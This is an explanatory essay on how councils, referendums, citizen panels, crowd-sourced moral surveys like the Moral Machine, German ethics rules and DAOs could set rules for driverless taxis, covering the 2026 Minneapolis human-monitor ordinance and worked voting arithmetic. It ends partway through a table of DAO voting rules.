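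Paying members $100 a day costs $20,000. The letters cost another $20,000, staff and facilitators $25,000, and meals, transport and childcare $5,000, bringing the total to $70,000. The city pays most of each member's fee on the last day to discourage people from dropping out. If the same share dropped out as in Washtenaw, 16 of the 40 people selected would remain.

Even with full attendance, the panel is too small to measure public opinion. A random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a vote of 24 to 16 does not mean that 60% of the city agrees. The council is paying to learn the reasons members give after hearing the evidence and each other.

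Before sending the first letter, the council resolves to vote on every recommendation within 60 days and to publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. No taxi may carry passengers until the council has voted. If the panel recommends a limit of three injuries a year and the council prefers six, the councillors must publicly explain why they would accept three more injuries.

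## Votes by residents and elected councils

A panel of residents can only advise the example city, but its council can make law by voting. A councillor usually gives notice of a proposed rule, city staff study its effects, a committee hears the public, and the full council votes. In many cities the mayor can then veto the result. In a referendum, residents vote on the rule themselves. The result of either kind of vote is binding, but it can be hard to tell what question the voters had in mind.

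### The Minneapolis ordinance

Minneapolis, Minnesota, has a 13-member council like the example city's. Waymo's cars appeared on its streets in November 2025 with people behind the wheel, and by October 2026 they had not carried a paying passenger. Minnesota has no specific law on autonomous vehicles. In March 2026, even a bill to study their safety failed on a tied committee vote, according to KAXE's *Self driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026). That left the cities to act, although it was unclear whether they had the legal power.

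In June, council member Robin Wonsley and several colleagues announced an ordinance called Workers Drive Minneapolis, backed by a drivers' association and several unions. In her newsletter, *Ward 2 Updates*, Wonsley (2026) put the question of what happens to people who drive for a living "first and foremost". The council voted unanimously to have staff study the effects of the vehicles, which she listed as labour, transit, infrastructure and sustainability, but not safety.

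The ordinance would require a company to have a city licence and to put a human monitor in the driver's seat of every driverless taxi, with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. The monitor would have to hold a driving licence and be paid at least the minimum wage. No other American city had such a rule, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*. The ordinance would take effect in October 2027, which Wonsley said would give the council time to amend it.

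More than 20 people spoke at a hearing on 22 September, and the council scheduled another session for the following week. Maurice Washington, a rideshare driver for 12 years, asked councillors not to leave 10,000 drivers dependent on the state, according to Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*. Other residents supported the cars, citing Waymo's crash record. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, said that drivers sometimes cancel his rides without warning and that poor transport keeps disabled people out of work. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) reports that Phoenix Stremski said her Tesla had tried to drive her into a 15-foot ditch during road construction. Her car needs a driver's supervision and a Waymo does not, so her story is a reason to ask how Waymo handles road works, but it isn't evidence that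 Waymo handles them badly.

On 1 October the council passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 6. FOX 9 first listed Jamison Whiting among eight supporters but later removed him. CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*, which accounts for all 13 members, lists him among the six opponents. Elizabeth Shaffer, another opponent, objected that the ordinance's authors had refused to wait for the full staff report, which the council expected that month. She also argued that residents, including disabled people, wanted the option of a driverless car. Waymo called the ordinance "a de facto ban" and said that none of the 15 other cities where it operated had a similar law.

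Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day. In a letter quoted in FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), he wrote that it ignored emergency response, traffic enforcement, liability and privacy "and instead requires a driver to sit in driverless vehicles". His spokesperson had already called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to take away the city's power to regulate, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). That worry was realistic, because proposed legislation before a Minnesota House committee would bar cities from requiring a licence or permit for automated vehicles.

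Overriding the veto needed nine votes, but on 15 October the supporters again had seven. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* gives the result as 7–5, so one member voted neither way. Wonsley promised to try again. On 14 October, the council of neighbouring St. Paul had chosen to study the vehicles before writing any rules.

The failed override left it unclear whether driverless taxis are legal in Minneapolis. FOX 9 reported that they could now operate without a person behind the wheel, and some council members read the law that way. State Senator Scott Dibble, who is drafting a statewide bill, disagrees because Minnesota's driving laws assume that a car has a driver.

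### Safety and jobs in the same ordinance

Wonsley gave both kinds of reason, saying the ordinance was "about public safety and protecting immigrant workers from losing their jobs to automation" (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*). On safety, she cited incidents in other cities where Waymo cars caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and passed stopped school buses. The table lists the concerns raised in Minneapolis and what a monitor could do about each.

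| Concern | What a monitor could do | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus | Move the car or brake, if paying attention | Fines, or a deadline for moving a car when a fire officer asks |
| Drivers lose their income | Provide some replacement jobs | A fee on robotaxi trips that pays displaced drivers |
| Human drivers turn away disabled riders | Nothing, and may bring the problem back | Enforcement against the drivers who do it |
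| Privacy, insurance and liability | Nothing | Separate rules on each |

Frey's letter understated the case for the first row. A person at the wheel can move a stuck car out of an ambulance's way. But people monitoring a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone.

Monitors are also an expensive way to prevent injuries. Suppose that the example city's taxis average 15 miles an hour over the working day and that a monitor earns $16 an hour. Driving 6 million miles then takes 400,000 hours, so monitors would fill 200 full-time jobs and cost $6.4 million a year, or a little over a dollar a mile. If the taxis would otherwise injure six people a year and attentive monitors prevented half of those injuries, the city's requirement would cost about $2.1 million for each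 injury avoided. If better software had already cut injuries to three a year and monitors still prevented half, the cost would be about $4.3 million. The safety argument for monitors therefore weakens as the cars get safer, but the jobs argument does not.

A council can properly protect livelihoods, and Wonsley was open about her priorities. But using one rule for both safety and jobs causes problems. If the crash data are good, a councillor who voted for monitors on safety grounds should be willing to drop them, but a colleague who voted for the jobs will not be. Residents can't tell from the vote which kind of councillor they have elected. A council that wanted to help drivers could instead charge the operator 50 cents a mile, which would raise $3 million a year in the example city, and judge the monitor requirement on safety alone.

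### Councils that can only make requests

Philadelphia's council held a hearing on Waymo on 12 May 2026, but the company sent written testimony instead of attending, PhillyVoice (2026) reported. Council members wanted to know how the cars collect data, how the police would ticket them and how secure the remote assistance was. Matthew Stanley, an engineering professor at Drexel University, testified that hacking the cars might not take serious skill. He added that Waymo might have protections against hacking, but that nobody from the company was there to answer.

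Waymo had little to lose by staying away, because Pennsylvania law makes the state transportation department, PennDOT, the sole regulator of autonomous vehicles. A company certified by PennDOT only has to give the city ten days' notice before it starts operating. A Waymo spokesperson said that reopening this decision in the city council "ignores the law". Council member Jim Harrity said, "These things are driving on our streets and we have no say."

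In September 2026, after months of headlines about driverless taxis impeding emergency crews, San Diego's council called for more safeguards (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). California's state agencies issue the permits, so the council could only make requests. A request can still work if the company wants local goodwill, as Coco did when it accepted the survey result in Chicago's 1st Ward. It works best when it is specific enough for outsiders to see whether the company complied, such as a request to move any stopped car within three minutes of a call from a fire officer.

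A council with no power over the permit should tell residents so before it invites them to testify. Otherwise people may take an afternoon off work to ask for a decision the council can't make.

### Letting residents decide directly

No American state or city appears to have held a binding public vote on autonomous vehicles between January 2025 and mid-October 2026. The closest precedent is California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020. It let ride-hailing companies keep treating their human drivers as independent contractors. Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on the campaign. The measure allowed the state legislature to amend it only with a seven-eighths majority.

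The advantage of a referendum over a council vote is that the people at risk can give or refuse their agreement directly. Its weaknesses are mostly in the drafting. Whoever writes the question decides what residents can choose between, and an operator with money can collect the signatures for a question that suits it. The result may also be difficult to change, which matters more for a robot fleet than for most subjects because the next software update may make a sensible limit on night driving outdated.

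If the example city wanted a referendum, it could ask residents whether driverless taxis may carry passengers at all, and leave speeds, streets and injury limits to the council. The ballot measure should specify when the council may revise the result. Waiting six months for the next regular election would result in one or two avoidable injuries if the taxis are twice as safe as the driving they replace.

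### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave an argument for trusting majorities that is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

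Three voters are enough to see why. If each is right with probability 0.6, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, because one person's mistake often meets two correct votes. For 13 voters, one adds up the chances that 7, 8 and so on up to 13 of them are right:

P = Σ C(13, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(13 − *k*), for *k* from 7 to 13

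Here C(13, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 13. With *p* at 0.6, the majority is right about 77% of the time. With *p* at 0.4, it is right about 23% of the time. The difference is greater in larger electorates. Among 10,001 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but at 49% it is right about 2% of the time. Holding a referendum on a technical question is therefore risky, because the result depends on whether the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

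The margin also affects how likely the majority is to be right. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and each of the 13 members is right with probability 0.6, the majority in a 9–4 vote has about an 88% chance of being right. In a 7–6 vote the chance is only 60%, because six votes on each side cancel and one remains. On a purely factual question, an outsider would learn no more from the Minneapolis vote of 1 October than from the opinion of one council member.

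Real councillors don't judge independently, most often because they share a source of information. In the extreme case, all 13 follow one staff briefing, and the council is right as often as the briefing is. In a milder case, the briefing is sound 80% of the time, and each councillor is right with probability 0.7 when it is sound and 0.2 when it is misleading. The average councillor is still right 60% of the time, and the majority is right about 75% of the time, only slightly less than before. But enlarging the electorate can never raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because a misleading briefing misleads most voters at once. Two briefings from people with different interests would help more than adding voters.

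Party discipline reduces the number of council members who can affect a decision. Suppose a party holds seven of the 13 seats, settles its position by a private majority vote and then votes as a bloc. Four of its members can then decide the outcome, and the six members outside the party cannot change it. The council is right about 71% of the time. If the seven simply follow their leader, the council is right only as often as the leader is, which is 60% of the time.

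It is hard to say whether this happened in Minneapolis. An eviction-notice ordinance had followed the same path in March, when the council passed it, Frey vetoed it and the override failed. Whiting had suggested a weaker version that might have become law, but his colleagues rejected it, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Ward 11 Scorecard* (2026). Stable blocs would produce this pattern, but so would 13 council members with steady and sincere opinions.

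Bundling safety with other issues in one vote does the most damage. Suppose that four of the 13 council members will vote for a monitor whatever the safety evidence, because they want to save jobs, and that the other nine judge safety alone and are each right with probability 0.6. If safety requires a monitor, only three of the nine need to vote for it, and the council is right 97% of the time. If safety doesn't require one, seven of the nine must vote against it, and the council is right 23% of the time. If both situations are equally likely, the council is right 60% of the time overall, no better than one of the nine deciding alone. The four are voting on jobs, not misjudging safety, but the total combines their votes with the nine votes about safety.

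### Objections to voting on safety

The obvious objection is that residents and councillors may not be competent to judge safety. They hear about the car that blocked an ambulance but never about the crash that a careful car avoided, so their errors may well lean the same way and put *p* below one half. The Minneapolis case gives this objection some support. The ordinance could not have protected anyone before October 2027, so waiting a few weeks for the staff report would have done almost no harm. The ordinance's drafters may have wanted to warn Waymo before it invested more, but a public notice could have done that.

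This is a good reason not to vote on whether a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, but a poor one for not voting on how many injuries to accept. The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Fischhoff and his colleagues argue that no single number defines acceptable risk, so experts have no correct answer to offer. The justification for a vote on that question has to be that the people who live with the risk, or representatives they can dismiss, agreed to it, rather than that the result is likely to be accurate.

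That agreement is more limited than it sounds, because a cyclist on the losing side has not consented to anything. The threat of being voted out is also fairly weak, because an election combines even more issues than an ordinance does. A Minneapolis resident who likes Wonsley's housing policy but dislikes her taxi policy has one vote for both. Still, any resident can find out how each of the 13 council members voted on the monitor and ask for their reasons, whereas few people could name the official who signs a PennDOT certificate.

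A more serious problem is that the people who get hurt may be in the minority. The cycling and walking group BikeMN points out in its *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Policy Position* that companies focus mainly on protecting occupants when they test and market these vehicles, although pedestrians, cyclists and people using mobility devices have the least protection in a crash. In the example city, 360,000 residents might save a few dollars on rides, while the 40,000 who walk or cycle along the busiest routes face most of the danger but have only a tenth of the votes.

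A minority can win over an elected council. Minneapolis's nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers are a small share of its population, but they won the support of a majority of the council because each had a great deal at stake and unions helped them to organise. Pedestrians rarely organise as a group. Disabled residents had interests on both sides, since a blind passenger may gain a reliable ride while the same car may endanger a wheelchair user at a crossing. One disabled witness therefore cannot represent all disabled residents before a council.

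Limits that a bare majority can't remove would protect the exposed group better than more say at the hearing. The limits have to work when injuries are rare, though. Suppose the fleet injures an average of three people a year and the risk is equal across five districts. If no district were allowed more than one injury a year, at least one would break the rule by chance alone in nearly half of all years. Low speed limits around schools and on busy walking routes protect people before anyone is hurt, and an inspector can check them in an afternoon.

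Some of the people at risk have no vote. If a fifth of the taxis' driving, or 1.2 million miles a year, takes place in neighbouring towns, then under a limit of three injuries per 6 million miles those towns could expect 0.6 injuries a year from a standard they never approved. A strict city can also shift risk to its neighbours by pushing the fleet's depots over its border. Shaffer made a similar objection, saying that Minneapolis was making policy that affected other jurisdictions.

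Moving the decision to the state gives a city's neighbours a vote, but it can leave the city itself with almost no say, as in Philadelphia. The city's transport staff were worried about how self-driving cars would deal with ambulances, a problem that local crews understand better than a state office does.

### A defensible vote in the example city

Before any hearing, the council should ask the city attorney for a published opinion on whether the council has the power to decide. If the state has pre-empted the subject, the council should send the state a specific request and should not present that request to residents as a decision.

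The council then keeps factual questions out of the vote. An independent statistician reports how many injuries the fleet would probably cause, how uncertain that estimate is and how each possible limit would affect fares. The operator and a pedestrians' group each publish a short reply, so that the councillors do not all depend on one briefing. The council waits two weeks after the last of these papers before voting. Councillors may still doubt the numbers, but they vote only on how much risk to accept.

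The council votes on jobs separately, on the same evening. The first motion sets the injury limit at either six or three a year, based only on safety, fares and who bears the risk. The second sets a fee for displaced drivers, which could be zero. A councillor who cares mostly about jobs can then support a high fee without pretending that the vehicles are unsafe. Members can still trade votes between the two motions, and some probably will, but residents can see both results.

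Before either motion, the council sets a speed limit of 20 miles an hour for the taxis near schools and on the main walking and cycling routes. Later councils need nine votes out of 13 to relax it. A threshold this high favours the existing rule. If 13 independent members are each right with probability 0.6, at least nine would back a justified change only 35% of the time, and an unjustified one about 3% of the time. This suits a rule that protects people who are easily outvoted. Nine votes would be a bad threshold for imposing a new restriction on a dangerous fleet, so the council keeps that threshold at seven.

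The neighbouring towns give evidence, and a condition that the council writes into the permit lets them ask the operator to keep out of named streets. As with the mini-public, no taxi carries passengers until the council has voted. A motion needs seven votes however many members attend, and each member gives a reason on the record. The injury limit lapses after two years unless the council renews it.

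If the council then votes 7 to 6 for a limit of three injuries instead of six, the limit is binding. The close vote shows that the city is divided about a question of values, which is a good reason to hold the review after one year instead of two, but it doesn't show that the limit is wrong.

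## Turning many people's moral judgements into robot rules

An injury limit for a whole fleet does not settle what a single taxi should do when every available manoeuvre will hurt somebody. Some computer scientists have proposed asking large numbers of people about imaginary crashes, fitting a statistical model to each person's answers, and using the votes these models predict to choose what the car does.

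### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016 and described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed. It would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 types that included a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, making 13 such choices per session.

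The researchers built the site as a game, let visitors share a summary of their choices on social networks, and hoped it would go viral. It did, and they collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories without drawing a sample.

Respondents most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one, averaged over everything else in the scene. They also favoured people who were crossing legally and, to varying degrees, people of higher status, fit people and women. They only slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving.

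About 490,000 respondents answered a questionnaire on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed a preference. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly. Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (mainly Latin America and France). The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people crossing illegally. A carmaker that followed these averages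 would have to program its cars differently for some countries.

### From answers to a decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to build a four-step system that can choose what an autonomous vehicle should do. They intend it only for cases where every technical way of avoiding a crash has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

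The first is to collect comparisons between pairs of outcomes. They had 18,254,285 of these from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

The second step is to model each respondent. A list of 23 numbers, *x*, describes each outcome: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 types, and how many there are in total. The model gives each respondent a list of 23 weights, *β*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score for that person, written *β·x*. Because people don't answer with perfect consistency, the model adds random noise to the scores. The probability that the respondent prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is then

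P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β·x* − *β·z*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 84%. A computer finds the weights that make the respondent's actual answers most likely.

In the third step, the system averages all the respondents' weights into a single list. It does this long before any crash, because a car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second. In the fourth step, the car uses the average weights to score each outcome that is still possible and chooses the one with the highest score.

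Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this last step gives the same result as a vote. If the averaged model is treated as the electorate, the top-scoring outcome wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including plurality and the Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each rank earns points. Engineers therefore don't have to choose between these rules. The proof does not guarantee that the averaged model represents the original respondents well.

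An example with three invented respondents shows what can go wrong. A taxi in the example city can hit a barrier and injure its two passengers, or continue straight and injure one pedestrian. For simplicity, the table shows how bad each respondent considers each injury, so the option with the lower total wins.

| Respondent | Per passenger | Per pedestrian | Two passengers | One pedestrian | Chosen outcome |
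|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Injure the pedestrian |
| Second | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Injure the pedestrian |
| Third | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Injure the passengers |
| Average | 1 | 2.33 | 2 | 2.33 | Injure the passengers |

Two of the three respondents would rather injure the pedestrian, but the car injures the passengers because the third respondent's weights are large enough to determine the average. In a vote among the three models, with the noise included, injuring the pedestrian would win by 56% to 44%. Consistent answers produce large weights in this kind of model, so a person who applies one rigid rule can influence the average more than a person who hesitates over each case.

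Such reversals seem to be rare in a large electorate. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two outcomes to choose from, and 95.1% with ten. This agreement between two calculations doesn't establish that the car would do what the respondents wanted. Noothigattu and colleagues say they couldn't check that because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together.

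The models of individual voters are the weak point. In a test on simulated voters whose true weights were known, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. The real respondents gave about 14 answers each, fewer than the number of weights the model has to estimate. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that this may be too few. They point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that respondents resemble one another, but each person's modelled vote then depends partly on other people's answers.

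The method looks more convincing in a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted about 90% of their choices correctly. These people knew the work, and because the charity makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, they can see the results and object to them.

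An open website is also easier to manipulate than a panel of known stakeholders. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the theory to more voting rules, leaves two kinds of cheating, lying about one's preferences and voting several times, for future research. A taxi company that wanted its cars to favour paying passengers would have a motive for both.

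### The German rules

Germany's federal transport minister gave the problem to an appointed committee, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which had 14 members under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. They included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the head of the federation of consumer organisations, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The president of the national automobile club was also a member, but nobody represented an organisation of pedestrians or cyclists. The commission held five plenary meetings, heard invited experts and took test drives. It does not mention any public consultation in its account of its procedure.

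The commission's 20 rules put human life before animals and property, as the Moral Machine's respondents did. But Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several others, and bars people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who have no part in it. According to Rule 8, genuine choices between one life and another depend so much on the situation that nobody can program them in an ethically unquestionable way.

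Rule 9 nevertheless allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reconciles this with the ban on offsetting by comparing it to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and everyone's risk falls. Similarly, software that minimises injuries can be in everyone's interest as long as it reduces every road user's risk equally.

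An update can reduce total injuries and still fail that condition. Suppose the example city's taxis injure four passengers and two pedestrians a year. An update that changed this to two passengers and three pedestrians would reduce the total from six to five, but it would fail because the risk to pedestrians would rise by half. An update that cut both figures by a quarter would pass. The commission could not agree on cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save, and it recommended further study.

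The government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Part of Rule 9 became law in 2021. Under the Autonomous Driving Act, as summarised by the Library of Congress (2021), a car's accident avoidance system must give the highest priority to human life. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. The act does not expressly forbid counting victims, according to the law firm CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. A car that used the Moral Machine's weights for age or sex would therefore break German law, but one that used only the weight for the number of victims might not.

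### What forced choices hide

The Moral Machine never gave its millions of respondents the option of treating everyone alike, so the 14 committee members may not have overruled them on age and sex. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of adding that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population, how cars should be programmed. Half had to choose which group to save, and when the groups were men and women, 87.7% of them chose the women. The other half could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so.

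In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the third answer was more attractive because, unlike the first two, it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study, where the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was at least 16 percentage points lower in that study on half of the questions, but the sample was also different, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. In the second study, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

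The reply also included unpublished data from the website. After the 13 dilemmas, 585,531 people had used sliders to set how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common choice for gender, fitness and social status, even though the same people had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas. The researchers think the dilemmas had exposed a bias that people would not want a car to act on. But the slider responses confirmed a strong preference for the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted people of all ages treated equally. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have discouraged people from moving it to the middle.

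The public therefore seems to agree with the German commission about gender and status, and the disagreement came mostly from the question people were asked. Public opinion about age is still uncertain. Awad and colleagues may well be right that a city should prepare for an outcry if a car spares an adult and kills a child.

### Dilemmas and ordinary driving

The Moral Machine's scenes also differ from the decisions that robotaxis make every day. The game assumes certainty about who is in front of the car and who will die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but needed them to keep the experiment manageable. A real car might have to choose between braking in a straight line, with a 10% chance of injuring one person, and swerving, with a 5% chance of injuring two. The expected number of injuries is 0.1 either way, and 40 million answers about deaths that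 were certain don't show which risk people would prefer.

Real dilemmas are probably also rare. Nobody has a good estimate of how often they occur, but if one injury in a hundred involved a true choice between victims, a fleet that injured six people a year would face such a choice about once every 17 years. Awad and colleagues reply that society needs an agreed rule however rare the cases are. That is fair, but it doesn't justify building a taxi that sorts every pedestrian by age and sex to prepare for one crash in 17 years. The German commission's Rule 5 instead focuses on preventing dilemmas through anticipatory driving, better brakes and restricted routes.

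Ordinary driving still involves moral choices about who bears risk. Suppose the example city's taxis overtake cyclists 2 million times a year. If they leave one metre of space, they hit two cyclists a year. If they wait until they can leave a metre and a half, they hit one, but each overtake takes three seconds longer, which adds about 1,700 hours a year to passengers' journeys. Software engineers already make such choices whenever they set a following distance or a speed. Residents could reasonably be asked how many hours of passengers' time they would give up to prevent one injury to a cyclist, and the answer would affect thousands of journeys a day.

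### Preferences and justifications

Even a perfect survey would measure only what most people prefer, which may differ from what a car ought to do. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. If majority preference were enough to justify a rule, a preference about race would count as much as one about the number of victims. Excluding race therefore requires some other basis, such as a principle of equal treatment, and that principle then limits which survey results can become rules.

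Noothigattu and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that philosophers have failed for centuries to agree on principles, so society's own view is the best available approximation. They also expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out. As with the jury theorem, this fails when people's errors lean in one direction, as they apparently did in favour of high-status characters. The researchers also ask whether gender and profession should determine "who lives and who dies", and they regard adding legal and ethical principles to the system as the most important next step. The modelled vote would then be used only for what the principles leave open.

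Awad and colleagues argue, more modestly, that policymakers should consider public preferences, though not necessarily as their main guide, because people won't buy or tolerate cars whose ethics they reject. This is a good reason for a regulator to find out what the public thinks before setting a rule, and to explain the rule carefully when it goes against public opinion.

A council's vote on an injury limit arguably has the same gap, but it at least rests on the agreement of residents or their representatives. The Moral Machine's respondents gave no such agreement. The website was built to study how people make these decisions, and Noothigattu and colleagues realised only afterwards that the data could also be used to automate them. Someone who clicked through 13 scenes in 2016 did not know that a model might one day vote on their behalf, and has no way to change that vote.

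The respondents were also not the people at risk, since almost none of them would ever cross the example city's streets. For the city, this matters more than the bias in the sample. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was self-selected and probably resembles internet users who are interested in driverless cars. The countries they compared contributed between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, so a simple average over respondents would give the country with the most respondents over 4,000 times as much influence as the one with the fewest. As with the online survey in Chicago's 1st Ward, more responses would not correct the bias.

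### Written rules for robots

Another drawback of averaged weights is that residents can't read them. A list of rules in plain language is easier to debate, and many robots can now use one because they are controlled by AI models that process text. Before the robot acts, the model checks the proposed action against the rules and rejects it if it breaks one. Researchers call such a list a robot constitution.

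*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, investigates who should write the list of rules. The researchers built a large set of test situations, the ASIMOV Benchmark, partly from real images and partly from hospital injury reports. AI models then generated rules from this material and amended them to cover exceptions. The researchers compared the decisions that followed from each set of rules, or constitution, with human judgements of desirable behaviour. Decisions under the best generated constitution matched the human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than decisions under human-written constitutions or no constitution.

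It makes sense for people to judge the robot's behaviour and for machines to draft the rules, because most people find it easier to recognise a dangerous act than to write a rule that covers every such act. But this arrangement gives great influence to whoever selects the people who judge. The 84.3% figure dates from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

A single agreement figure is a poor measure of safety. Imagine a test of 200 proposed actions, of which residents consider 160 acceptable and 40 dangerous. A constitution that forbids nothing would match their judgements 80% of the time. Another might score 84% by refusing 32 harmless actions and allowing no dangerous ones, which would make the robot annoying, but it would get the same score by allowing 32 of the 40 dangerous actions, which could be lethal. A useful report gives the two kinds of error separately and lists every dangerous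 action that the rules allowed.

### Public judgements in the example city

The example city could use residents' judgements to test written rules and to set trade-offs in ordinary driving, such as passengers' time against cyclists' safety, but it should not use them to rank people. The council therefore begins with a short list of limits that no survey can change. Human safety comes before property, and the taxis' software may not use age, sex, disability or social status to decide whom to protect. The ban also has to cover substitutes for these traits. For example, a rule that favours whoever can jump aside fastest would discriminate against old and disabled people.

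The city then draws a random sample of residents and asks each person to compare 20 pairs of driving policies, with the option of answering "no difference". The model estimates only four weights, which cover injuries to passengers, injuries to people outside the car, delay and property damage. Twenty answers should be enough to estimate four weights much better than 14 could estimate 23. The statistician reports the results for cyclists and pedestrians separately, since they bear most of the risk. A mini-public examines the findings and recommends a rule. The council votes on that rule in words that a resident can understand, for example that a taxi must leave a metre and a half when it overtakes a cyclist, or wait.

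Before the rule takes effect, a new random group of residents judges 200 actions that were not used to draft it, and an independent tester checks whether the software would allow them. The council could require the software to refuse all 40 of the dangerous ones. Software that passes this test could still allow about 7% of dangerous actions in general, so the city needs many more cases and a record of what the taxis do in traffic. The residents' verdicts also can't show whether a taxi will detect a cyclist in the rain in time to follow the rule, so engineers have to establish that with physical tests.

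## Votes by token holders over robot networks

Members of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) agree to vote on decisions, unlike the Moral Machine's respondents, who never agreed to vote on what a car should do. A program can then carry out the members' decision without waiting for an official. Several projects aim to govern robots this way, but most have built far less than they describe.

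### From proposal to execution

A blockchain is a record of transactions kept in identical copies on many computers and designed so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain and run by the same computers. A DAO keeps its voting rules, and often its money, in smart contracts.

Suppose riders and investors own the example city's fleet through a DAO, and one member wants the taxis to leave cyclists one metre of space instead of a metre and a half. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure, which DAOs copied from Bitcoin. The member posts a public document with the reasons for the change, its exact specification and its effect on existing software. Editors give the document a number and a category. Other members criticise it, and the author revises it until there is rough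 agreement. The author then declares it final, and the token holders vote.

If the proposal passes, the smart contract changes the setting. Some DAOs first impose a timelock, a compulsory delay that gives people time to spot and block a malicious change. Ballandies and colleagues think DAOs have put much more effort into voting than into deliberation. Few members have the technical skill to write a good proposal, and discussion can be slow.

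Automatic execution also has limits. A contract can change a number on the blockchain, but the taxis will leave less space only if their software reads that number and applies it. The contract also has no direct access to data about physical events, so it relies on an outside service, called an "oracle", to supply it.

Some votes have no automatic effect. Helium is a wireless network whose members install the equipment and vote on its rules. When one proposal fell short of the required turnout, Helium's management approached an influential voter who had opposed it, and he announced that he had changed his mind. According to Ballandies and colleagues, Helium then accepted the proposal without repeating the vote on the blockchain. They conclude that such votes don't bind the company, and that a DAO in charge of physical machines should tell its members beforehand how decisions are really made.

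### Counting the votes

DAOs use many voting rules. The five below are the most relevant to robots.

| Rule | How it works | Main danger for a robot fleet |
|---|---|---|
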